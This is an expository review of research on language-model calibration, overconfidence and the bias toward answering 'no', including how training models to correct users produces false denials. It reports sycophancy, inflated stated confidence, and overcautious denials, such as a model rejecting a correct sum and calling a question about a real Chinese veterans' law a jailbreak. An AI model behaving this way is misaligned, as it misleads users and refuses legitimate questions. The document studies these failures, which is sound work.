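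The high confidence appears late in the model's computation. A language model processes text through a series of layers, 32 of them in Mistral-7B. The logit lens shows which token the model would choose if it stopped at a given layer. Huang and colleagues applied it to answers whose final confidence was at least 95%. Through roughly the first 85% of the layers, the leading token's score was barely higher than the runner-up's. The gap then grew to more than 4 points within three layers, which makes the leading token at least 55 times as likely as the runner-up.

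Right and wrong answers followed almost the same path, so this late jump can't be used to flag errors. However, the middle layers do contain information about reliability. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of a Mistral-7B model after DPO separated confident right answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80. In a similar test on a post-trained Mistral-7B, answer probability scored only 0.66. The model's answer probabilities apparently don't reflect all of its internal information about reliability.

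### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model states higher confidence in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. They presented each option from MMLU multiple-choice questions in two ways, as the assistant's earlier reply and as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The model had not chosen most of these answers, so the difference in its ratings comes from who appears to have given the answer.

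On average over the six open models, confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by 15.8 points when measured as the probability of "true", 18.1 points when stated as a percentage, and 26.8 points when stated as a phrase. The gap varied a lot between models. For percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed gaps of 8 to 22 points depending on the measure. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options, though the average gaps there were mostly smaller.

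The model rated its own answers higher than the user's, which is the opposite of what flattery would produce. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer was good.

Given this bias, a simple remedy is to put the model's answer in a user message before asking for its confidence. This needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. Compared with the usual way of asking, it lowered the average ECE by 0.098 to 0.261, depending on the measure. Some overconfidence remains. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options were shown as the assistant's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were shown as the user's. The same check would work on a yes-or-no question, where the confidence in "yes" and in "no" should also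 add up to 100%.

### The components behind stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one, changed nothing else, and had the model rate its confidence again.

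In some cases the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correction. Zhao and colleagues used these cases to trace which components were raising its confidence rating. A small number of components, mainly in the middle and late layers, produced most of the effect, and within each model they were largely the same across three sets of questions. Further tests suggested that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, mostly regardless of whether it is correct.

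To confirm that these components cause the inflation, the researchers subtracted part of the components' usual signal while the model rated its answers. On PopQA, this lowered the ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.07. The improvements on MMLU were smaller.

Llama's ECE of 0.02 overstates the quality of its confidence ratings. The Brier score at that setting was 0.161, worse than the 0.146 at a weaker setting with an ECE of 0.063. The stronger setting probably brought the ratings closer to the average accuracy while making them less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

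The experiments show where inflated ratings arise in these models, but not whether post-training caused them. Zhao and colleagues suspect it did, but they would need to trace the same components in the base models to test this. The late-layer jump that Huang and colleagues found does not directly support their suspicion either, because it concerns answer probability rather than stated confidence.

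### Hard questions and easy ones

Average overconfidence depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Across all the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, but most were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension.

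These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, a test in which only difficulty varies. Given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, the model guesses their age at death and estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from U.S. government life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

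Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In the extreme case, a model that always gives 80% confidence will be overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy for models from a dozen families and sizes, and found much more overconfidence on hard tasks than on standard ones. The GPT model was overconfident by 11 points on standard tasks and 37 on hard ones, and the Gemini model by 10 and 34. The Claude model was underconfident by 2.5 points on standard tasks and overconfident by 20 on hard ones.

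However, difficulty cannot explain the results of Huang and colleagues, because the base models had low calibration errors on the same questions even though they got only about half of them right. The hard–easy effect is still a reason to expect worse calibration on little-known rules than on the trivia that many tests use.

Michael and colleagues also used LifeEval to compare five models sold as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. Their confidence also correlated much more strongly with the true probability, at 0.94 against 0.48. All 11 models had been through post-training, so the reasoning models' results show that post-training does not always leave stated confidence badly inflated. The two groups also differed in other ways,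 including size, and the study had no base models, so it can't show which part of training made the difference. LifeEval may also suit reasoning models unusually well, because a model that remembers the life tables can calculate the answer.

### Evidence that post-training does less harm

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3. The post-trained versions had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the base versions across model sizes, with all three ways of measuring confidence.

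This improvement contradicts two results for the same family of models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised the ECE of Qwen3 4B from 0.04 to 0.24 on multiple-choice questions, and Huang and colleagues found a rise from 0.04 to 0.40 in Qwen3-8B on short-answer questions. The difference must come from the choice of questions, the prompt or the method of measuring confidence, but it is unclear which. Harm to calibration is the more common finding and appears in several families of models, whereas the improvement comes from one. Still, the conflict shows that the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, depends on how researchers measure it.

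Post-training can also inflate a model's probabilities while leaving them in a useful order. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on difficult factual questions with four options. Its raw probabilities were far too extreme. To match them to its accuracy, the researchers had to divide the underlying scores by 4.1, a correction called temperature scaling. With only two options, this would turn a probability of 99% into about 75%. The corrected probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. The correction did not affect the AUROC, because temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores.

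The probabilities of a base model can also guide the correction. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used small base models this way and reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21% to 7%. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B post-trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, it reduced the ECE on medical exam questions from 25% to 5%. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.90 shows that post-training had not destroyed the information in its probabilities. The lower ECE alone does not show this, because rescaling could have lowered it even if that information had been lost.

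Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether models act on their confidence. They gave GPT-4o the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and told it to be cautious. Its corrected confidence from the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of declining as question difficulty or any other factor they tested. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

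A further experiment altered the internal state of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it toward low confidence made it decline 66.5% of the questions, and pushing it toward high confidence cut this to 7.0%. The model's internal confidence therefore affects whether it answers. A model that gives a flat "no" when it has no option to decline may still have a usable internal signal of doubt.

GPT-4o used that signal rather inefficiently. Without the option to decline, it answered 63.7% of the questions correctly and 36.3% incorrectly. With that option, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Its errors fell by 63% and its right answers by 53%. Declining at random would have reduced both by the same proportion, so its choices were only somewhat better than random. Its probabilities separated right from wrong answers well enough that a program that declined whenever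 the probability was too low could have removed as many errors and kept more of the right answers.

### Figures for recent commercial models

Developers publish little to help users judge how far to trust a current assistant's confidence. In 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents gave results for dozens of ability and safety tests, but the researchers found no calibration figures. They note that they may have missed isolated cases.

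Outside researchers can measure stated confidence, and Meyer and colleagues' results are encouraging. On their 99 trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 92% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.048, and DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time with an ECE of 0.029. Stated confidence also separated right from wrong answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek.

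But those AUROC figures are based on only eight and nine errors. Most of the questions were also easy for these models, and the hard–easy effect predicts the least overconfidence on easy questions. The automatic scoring had marked three of Claude's right answers and four of DeepSeek's as wrong, which made both models look more overconfident than they were. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold, so an application using that threshold would show different answers without a warning.

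Since companies such as Anthropic do not release their base models, outsiders can't tell how post-training changed these figures. But they can test whether good calibration on trivia carries over to other kinds of writing. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for 100 claims about the lives of 20 people, with a confidence for each, and checked them against Wikipedia. The model's average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that it contradicted.

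## The bias toward answering "no"

A high calibration error does not show whether a model errs toward "yes" or "no". Negative bias is a tendency to answer "no" more often than the facts or the model's own knowledge warrant. The evidence for this bias is more mixed than the evidence for overconfidence. Some models lean heavily toward "no" on questions they cannot answer, others lean toward "yes", and a change of wording can reverse the direction.

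A model can answer "no" for three different reasons. Suppose a claimant asks, "Can people on unemployment benefits in Mississippi have state income tax withheld? Answer yes or no." The model may answer "no" because its information supports that answer. It may favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning. Or it may favour the last option in the prompt, which here is "no".

Rewording the question can distinguish these preferences. If the claimant asks whether Mississippi refuses to withhold the tax, a model that rejected the original claim should now answer "yes", while a model that favours the word "no" will still answer "no". If the instruction becomes "Answer no or yes", a model that favours the last option will switch to "yes". The remedy depends on the cause. Showing the model the statute can correct a mistaken belief, but a preference for a word calls for a different question format.

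### Questions the model cannot answer

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared two formats for the same question. In the yes-no format, the model writes "yes" or "no". In the multiple-choice format, it picks either a statement, such as "Restaurants associate meatballs with the wrong country of origin", or its negation. A model that answers "no" more often than it picks the negation is probably reacting to the format.

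The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o on seven public question sets. They first sorted the questions into three groups for each model: those it could answer, those it got wrong, and those it said it could not answer. On the three sets of yes-no questions, the model chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know". The researchers presented these options in three different orders and kept only the questions on which the model's choice stayed the same. On the other four sets, which had short answers such as a name, the model answered freely or replied "Unanswerable".

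The researchers then turned the short-answer questions into yes-no questions by inserting either the right answer or a wrong one, in roughly equal numbers. For each format, they measured the lean toward "no" as a difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{acc}(\text{items where "no" is right})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{items where "yes" is right})$$

The negative bias score is half the difference between the two formats:

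$$\mathrm{NBS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes-no}}-\Delta_{\text{multiple choice}}\right)$$

For example, on the questions GPT-4o could not answer in MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it was 3.3 percentage points less accurate on "no" items than on "yes" items in the multiple-choice format, so Δ was −0.033. In the yes-no format, it was 44.5 points more accurate on the "no" items, so Δ was 0.445. The score is half the difference between the two, (0.445 + 0.033)/2, or about 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1.

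The subtraction is needed because a lean toward "no" can be reasonable. Someone who has no idea who directed a film should doubt any particular name, since most people did not direct it. Someone who wrongly believes that Smith directed it will answer "no" to every other name, including the real director's. These reasons apply equally to a choice between two statements, so the subtraction should remove most of their effect.

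Song and colleagues report that the score was positive in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and question set where the model lacked the knowledge. That would be 24 cases, although the detailed results in their appendix give 23. Averaging those results over the seven sets shows how the score depends on knowledge:

| Model | Knew the answer | Had the answer wrong | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
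| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

In three of the four models, the bias grew as knowledge got worse. Song and colleagues describe it as a shortcut in which a model that lacks the answer says "no". Mistral accounts for four of the five exceptions and has a negative average in every column, so not every model takes the shortcut. Size does not explain the difference, because GPT-4o is far larger than Mistral and more biased.

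The bias toward "no" can be extreme. On the MuSiQue questions that Qwen could not answer, Δ in the yes-no format was 0.971. Accuracy on the "no" items cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy on the "yes" items (the model's recall) was at most 2.9%, meaning that Qwen rejected nearly every true claim in the group.

A model can have a positive score without saying "no" too often. On medical research questions it could not answer, GPT-4o leaned toward "yes" in both formats, but its score was positive (0.15) because it leaned that way less in the yes-no format. Some groups are also small, such as Llama's group of unknown questions from one set, which had only 32 items. Still, when the models lacked the answer, they leaned toward "no" on average in the yes-no format. Their accuracy was higher on "no" items than on "yes" items by 83 points for Qwen, 55 for Llama, 27 for GPT-4o and 6 for Mistral.

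### What changes to the prompt can do

Giving the models a passage that contained the answer reduced the bias. On the questions they could not answer from memory, the average bias score fell from 0.35 to 0.09 in Llama, from 0.28 to 0.10 in Qwen and from 0.21 to 0.07 in GPT-4o. But even with the passage, Qwen was 41 points more accurate on "no" items than on "yes" items in the yes-no format. The test was also easier than ordinary retrieval, which may return the wrong passage or none.

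Letting the models reply "Unanswerable" brought the average lean in the yes-no format close to zero in Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o on the same group of questions. It worked because the models withdrew many more "no" answers than "yes" answers, but some of the withdrawn answers were right:

| Model | False denials withdrawn (answer unknown) | Right "no" answers withdrawn (answer known) | Right "yes" answers withdrawn (answer known) |
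|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 60% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 41% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 7% | 3% |

GPT-4o had by far the best results with the option to abstain. It withdrew most of its false denials on unknown questions and kept nearly all its correct answers on known ones. For Qwen, the option mainly changed the default reply from "no" to an abstention. Qwen withdrew almost every false denial, but also most of its well-founded "no" answers. Even on known questions, it withdrew 69% of its false denials and 60% of its correct "no" answers, so its abstentions barely separated the two.

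Step-by-step reasoning raised the negative bias score in all four models on the questions they could not answer, but not for the same reason. In the yes-no format, GPT-4o's lean toward "no" grew from 27 points to 42, and Mistral's grew from 6 to 33. Llama's and Qwen's hardly changed. Their scores rose because reasoning reduced their tendency to pick the negative statement in the multiple-choice format, which widened the gap between the two formats.

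One of GPT-4o's answers shows how reasoning can lead to a false denial. GPT-4o was asked whether the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. Without reasoning, it correctly answered "yes". With reasoning, it correctly named the author, Matt Cohen, but wrote that it knew of no widely available information that he had attended, and answered "no". It treated a lack of evidence that he had attended as evidence that he had not. A model that cannot recall a regulation could similarly conclude that the regulation does not exist.

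The easiest remedy was to label the options, as in "(A) Yes (B) No", so that the model writes a letter instead of a word. In every model except Mistral, this usually reduced the bias toward "no" and improved overall performance. An application could ask the model for a letter and show the user the corresponding word. The improvement suggests that having to write "no" is part of the problem, although a list of options can introduce a bias toward a particular letter or position.

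### Attention to the word "no"

In an earlier study by the same group, *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the bias inside the model. They tested models on yes-no versions of reasoning problems, including mathematics and logic. Most of the models had high precision but low recall. Llama 3 8B also gave its "no" answers with more confidence than its "yes" answers, so in that model the bias and the overconfidence appeared together.

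Yu and colleagues explain this bias through attention heads, the components of a language model that set how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. A typical test prompt tells the model to answer "Yes" or "No". The researchers scored each head by how much attention it gave to these two words and how far it favoured "No". In four open models, the correlation between the total score and the model's confidence in "no" ranged from 0.36 to 0.63. The highest-scoring heads overlapped by 74% to 80% across three kinds of problem, which suggests that they favour "No" regardless of the question.

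The researchers then retrained the highest-scoring heads, which narrowed the gap between precision and recall without reducing general ability. That is better evidence of a causal role than the correlations are. But the right answer to every training example was "yes", so retraining any heads would probably have caused some shift toward "yes". The account also depends on the word "No" appearing in the prompt, so it cannot explain a false denial when a user asks whether a rule exists and lists no options.

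### Models that lean the other way

Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, found that yes-no bias had no consistent direction across 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. They used two sets of simple questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. One set asked about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other first gave a sentence of context, such as that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then asked whether Chao is helping Yan.

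With no instructions or examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the first set of questions, and three leaned toward "no" on the second. Adding an instruction and two worked examples switched the MPT models from "yes" to "no" on the first set. Models in the same family usually leaned the same way under the same conditions, so the direction depends on the model, the questions and the prompt.

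Bhatt and Ivanova removed nearly all of the bias by measuring the average difference between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on a sample of the questions, then shifting the probabilities to cancel it. This also raised accuracy slightly. The method relies on knowing that half the right answers are "yes", and nobody knows that share for the questions people ask about obscure regulations.

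In the logic benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, 14 models were more accurate when the right answer was "no" and 15 when it was "yes". Models from the same developer could differ sharply. In the Qwen3 series, the smallest model answered "yes" to nearly everything, the 4-billion-parameter model was 57 points more accurate on "no" items, and the 8-billion-parameter model leaned toward "yes" again. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini was 34 points more accurate on "no" items and Claude Opus 4.7 was 25 points more accurate on them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 points more accurate on "yes" items.

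Small differences in wording greatly changed how often the same model said "yes". Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" 24% of the time when asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but 85% of the time when asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". This may be because questions that begin "Is it not correct that" can sound like requests for agreement. A claimant who asks "Isn't there a rule about this?" might therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Is there a rule about this?"

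*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) seems to provide the clearest evidence of a bias toward the word "no". Braun gave five models short legal texts and asked them to choose between two descriptions of each text, then turned the choice into a yes-no question, such as whether a sentence is a definition. In English, the number of "no" answers was 31% to 203% higher than the number of times the model had chosen the second description. This result agrees with Song and colleagues' conclusion that a yes-no format attracts more negative answers.

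Braun also asked whether the model *disagreed* that the first description was right. "No" then means that the first description is right. The paper concludes that in English the models were drawn to the word "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, with one exception in the disagreement format. But it reaches this conclusion by comparing the "no" answers to the disagreement question with the earlier choices of the *second* description. Matching each answer to its meaning gives a different picture. All three columns below show the share of English answers that reject the first description:

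| Model | Chose the second description | Said "no" to the first description | Said "yes", they disagreed with the first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

The last column is higher than the first for all five models. A preference for the word "no" would make it lower, because answering "no" in that column accepts the description. A tendency to reject whatever description the question offers therefore fits the counts better. Confusion over the double negative may also have contributed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

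Some of the extra "no" answers were correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the neutral choice to a yes-no question increased correct "no" answers by 92% and false denials by only 12%. In Gemma 2, correct "no" answers rose by 117%, but false denials rose by 330%. The harm from a bias toward "no" therefore depends on which mistakes the model was making before.

### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

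*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate the three preferences. Huang ran 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The questions were about 20 moral dilemmas, such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. These questions have no agreed right answers, so the results measure inconsistency and cannot show how often a model denies something true.

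The design varies one feature at a time while the dilemma stays the same. One prompt asks whether the model approves of a course of action, and another, in a separate conversation, asks whether it opposes it. A model with a settled view should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so answering "no" to both reflects something other than its view of the dilemma. The design also varies whether "yes" or "no" comes first in the prompt. An effect that reverses with the order is due to position, while one that persists in both orders seems to be due to the word itself.

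A bias toward or against "yes" could apply to the word or to the affirmative verdict. To separate the two, the study replaces "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varies which letter stands for the affirmative, along with the order and the wording. If the model still favours the affirmative across these variations, its bias is toward the verdict itself.

Huang expresses each preference on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative value means the model favors the word "no", the last option or the negative verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had the largest overall lean in the study, at −0.91. Its preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70 and its preference for the last option −0.21, while its preference for either verdict was close to zero. A word preference of −0.70 could arise, for example, if the model endorsed a course of action 15% of the time when "yes" meant endorsing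 it and 85% of the time when "no" did.

GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite profile. Its overall lean without reasoning was only −0.08, and its word effect was −0.03, so a simple test with reversed questions would have shown almost no bias. Yet it had a pull of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, the largest in the study. The pull appeared again when Huang replaced A and B with other pairs of labels. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar but weaker pull. These results are a reason not to assume that all current models err toward "no" by default.

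Dilemmas on which a model had a firm view showed little bias. The bias was largest where the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that the model endorses a course of action:

$$P(\text{endorse})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the course, estimated from separate ratings on numerical scales. The model's pull toward the word "yes" or "no" is *m*, which the formula adds when "yes" means endorsing the course and subtracts when "no" does. A smaller *s* means the model is more decisive. Suppose *m* is −0.2, a pull toward "no", and *s* is 0.2. An undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the course 27% of the time when that requires "yes" and 73% of the time when it requires "no". If θ is 0.8, it does so 95% and 99% of the time, so the same pull makes little difference.

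Song and colleagues found much the same pattern on factual questions, where the bias was strongest when the model did not know the answer. Whether a model is morally undecided or doesn't know a fact, a weak preference for "no" can determine its answer because it has no stronger reason to answer otherwise. If so, a model could look unbiased when tested on familiar facts but still lean heavily toward "no" on questions about little-known rules.

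Reasoning generally reduced the largest preferences for words and positions in Huang's study, but it raised the bias score in the older models that Song and colleagues tested. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's overall lean moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting had only small preferences of every kind. In Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning nearly removed the preference for a position but left the preference for a word. Sonnet 4.6 also did not always reason when asked to, and at the low setting it produced no reasoning in 96.5% of trials.

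Huang also removed the fixed answers. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and a second model recorded each choice. Two such judges, from different model families, agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. The recorded decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. For a factual question, the equivalent would be to ask what the state's rule is and derive the "yes" or "no" from the reply.

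### Does post-training cause the bias?

Song and colleagues did not study training and left it to future work. The most direct evidence that post-training creates a bias toward "no" comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared language models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. Most of the models, but not the people, were biased toward "no", so the models' advice could flip when the question was reworded. Separately, the models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did.

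In their last experiment, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the version tuned as a chatbot had a strong bias toward "no", and the base model did not. The third version, Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments instead of being tuned as a chatbot, and it also lacked the bias. So further training does not automatically produce the bias, and what the model learns from must matter.

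The comparison covers only one family of models and only moral questions. It also treats chatbot training as a whole, so it cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or some other step caused the bias. The base model's lack of bias is hard to interpret, because a model that follows instructions poorly may answer nearly at random, which would also produce no bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), concluded only that the biases "likely" arise from fine-tuning for chatbots, which is a fair reading of the evidence.

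Bhatt and Ivanova's results suggest the opposite. They compared eight base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size. On average, the tuned versions were less biased on both sets of questions and with both kinds of prompt, by 0.04 to 0.17 on a scale where a model that always gives the same answer scores 1. This comparison covers more model families and uses factual questions, but the questions were easy, so it could miss a bias that appears mainly when a model doesn't know the answer.

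Post-training in itself is unlikely to cause a general bias toward "no", since about half of the post-trained assistants that Hasan and colleagues tested leaned toward "yes". Reward training can still enlarge an existing bias. Whether it also creates one probably depends on the examples and rewards that developers choose. Training a model to correct its users could plausibly create a bias toward "no", since it may teach the model to reject true claims along with false ones.

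## How training models to correct users produces false denials

Developers train assistants to correct users to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. In the first, a model withdraws a right answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" In the second, the model adopts an error in the user's question, although it can answer correctly when the error is left out. They tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. When the question contained an error, accuracy fell from 48–57% to 7–12%.

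An obvious remedy is to train the model on examples in which an assistant rejects a false claim. These examples show the model when to say "no", but seldom when not to. The model can then learn to reject a form of question instead of a false claim, and it will deny true claims in the same form.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training models to correct users produces false denials. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk can also contain accidental patterns, such as a phrasing that always precedes a denial, and the model learns those too.

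### The lightning rod

TÜLU 3 is one of the few assistants whose developers have released all of their training data. Its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples include a set of about 11,000, called CoCoNot, that teaches the model to push back against users and reject their premises. About 250 of these concern false claims about inventions. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer begins by saying that he didn't.

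The trained model also rejects true claims of this kind. When asked what year Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, TÜLU 3 replied that he did not invent it. Only about one in 3,800 training examples had the form that led to this mistake.

The mistake is unsurprising given the penalty used in fine-tuning. If all 250 questions of the form "When did X invent Y?" call for a denial, a model can avoid the penalty by always denying the invention. The developers wanted it to check each claim against what it has learned, which would also avoid the penalty, but these examples don't favour checking over always denying.

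Now suppose the developers add 250 questions about real inventions, with ordinary answers. A model that relies only on the question's form can do no better than give denial a probability of 50%, which gives an average penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, on the choice between denying and accepting. A model that checks the claim can bring this penalty close to zero, so training now favours checking.

Murray and colleagues tested this by training versions of the model with different numbers of both kinds of example. Removing the rejections of false inventions reduced the false denials, and so did adding correct answers about real ones. All the versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so on this test the changes did little to weaken that ability. Leaving out all of CoCoNot also lowered the general rate of false denials, which suggests that its other examples had made the model more likely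 to contradict users too.

The researchers changed the training data and saw the behaviour change, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. One main limit is that the experiment repeated only supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages might have altered the result. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened three other accidental habits of TÜLU 3, such as giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, but generally did not remove them.

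The other limit, which matters more for obscure regulations, is that a model can check a claim only if it knows the answer. If it has never come across an invention, it may have only the form of the question to go on, and balanced examples would at best teach it to deny about half of such claims. So adding famous inventions to the training data may not stop a model from denying little-known rules.

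TÜLU 3 also denied fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were themselves rejections of false inventions. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to deny inventions in short questions with nothing before them, as in the training data, and that any earlier text makes the prompt less like that data.

### Finding failures and tracing them to data

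Developers usually discover habits like this only after release. Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF to find them earlier. SURF takes a description of a failure, such as a model telling users they are wrong when they are right, and searches for prompts that cause it.

The search starts from a list of features that prompts can have, such as "contains technical content" or "asks for only yes or no". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The model under test answers them, and another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The program keeps the worst failures and gives each feature *a* a weight:

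$$w(a)=\sum_{j:\,a\in A_j}s_j$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score of stored failure *j*, and *A<sub>j</sub>* is the set of features in its prompt. A feature that appears in two failures with scores of 91 and 73 has a weight of 91 + 73 = 164. The next round is about five times as likely to pick that feature as one that appears only in a single failure with a score of 31. Over 5 to 15 rounds, the prompts concentrate on whatever makes the model fail.

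A second program, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. The researchers could use it on TÜLU 3 but not on commercial models, because it needs access to that data. One language model describes the faulty answer without being told what is wrong with it, and another picks out the features most responsible for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 closest matches among the features of the training answers and counts which features are most common in the questions paired with those answers. If one of these also appears in the prompt that produced the faulty answer, it is the likely trigger. This shows only that the feature and the behaviour are correlated in the training data, so the researchers also retrained the model.

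### A correct sum and a real law

When a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replies, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The reply contains the right answer, so the error can't come from a gap in the model's knowledge. Haiku rejected most small sums presented in this form, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many of them.

Murray and colleagues then asked Haiku about another sum in 60 ways, 20 times each. It said "no" every time to 33 of them and never to 16. These are some of the results:

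| Question | Share of "no" answers |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is this true: 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? Answer only yes or no. | 95% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is 2+5≠7? | 100% (the right answer) |

The researchers found no clear pattern in the wording. In the last row, however, Haiku said "no" both when asked if the two sides were equal and when asked if they were unequal, which looks more like a preference for the word "no" than a considered rejection of the sum. Training to correct users could produce such a preference, but Anthropic has not released Haiku's training data, so nobody outside the company can trace the preference as Murray and colleagues did for TÜLU 3.

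In another example, a model was asked whether it remembered Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law and answered, "No, that's a fabricated jailbreak attempt." A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Murray and colleagues use the answer, which scored 91 out of 100, to illustrate their scoring. They do not name the model.

The article is real. The official Chinese text, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国退役军人保障法* (2020), has 85 articles and took effect on 1 January 2021. In China Daily's English version, *Veterans Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), Article 33 allows military units to offer vocational training and further education to personnel before discharge, as long as military tasks come first. It also requires local veterans' departments to help the units with this training.

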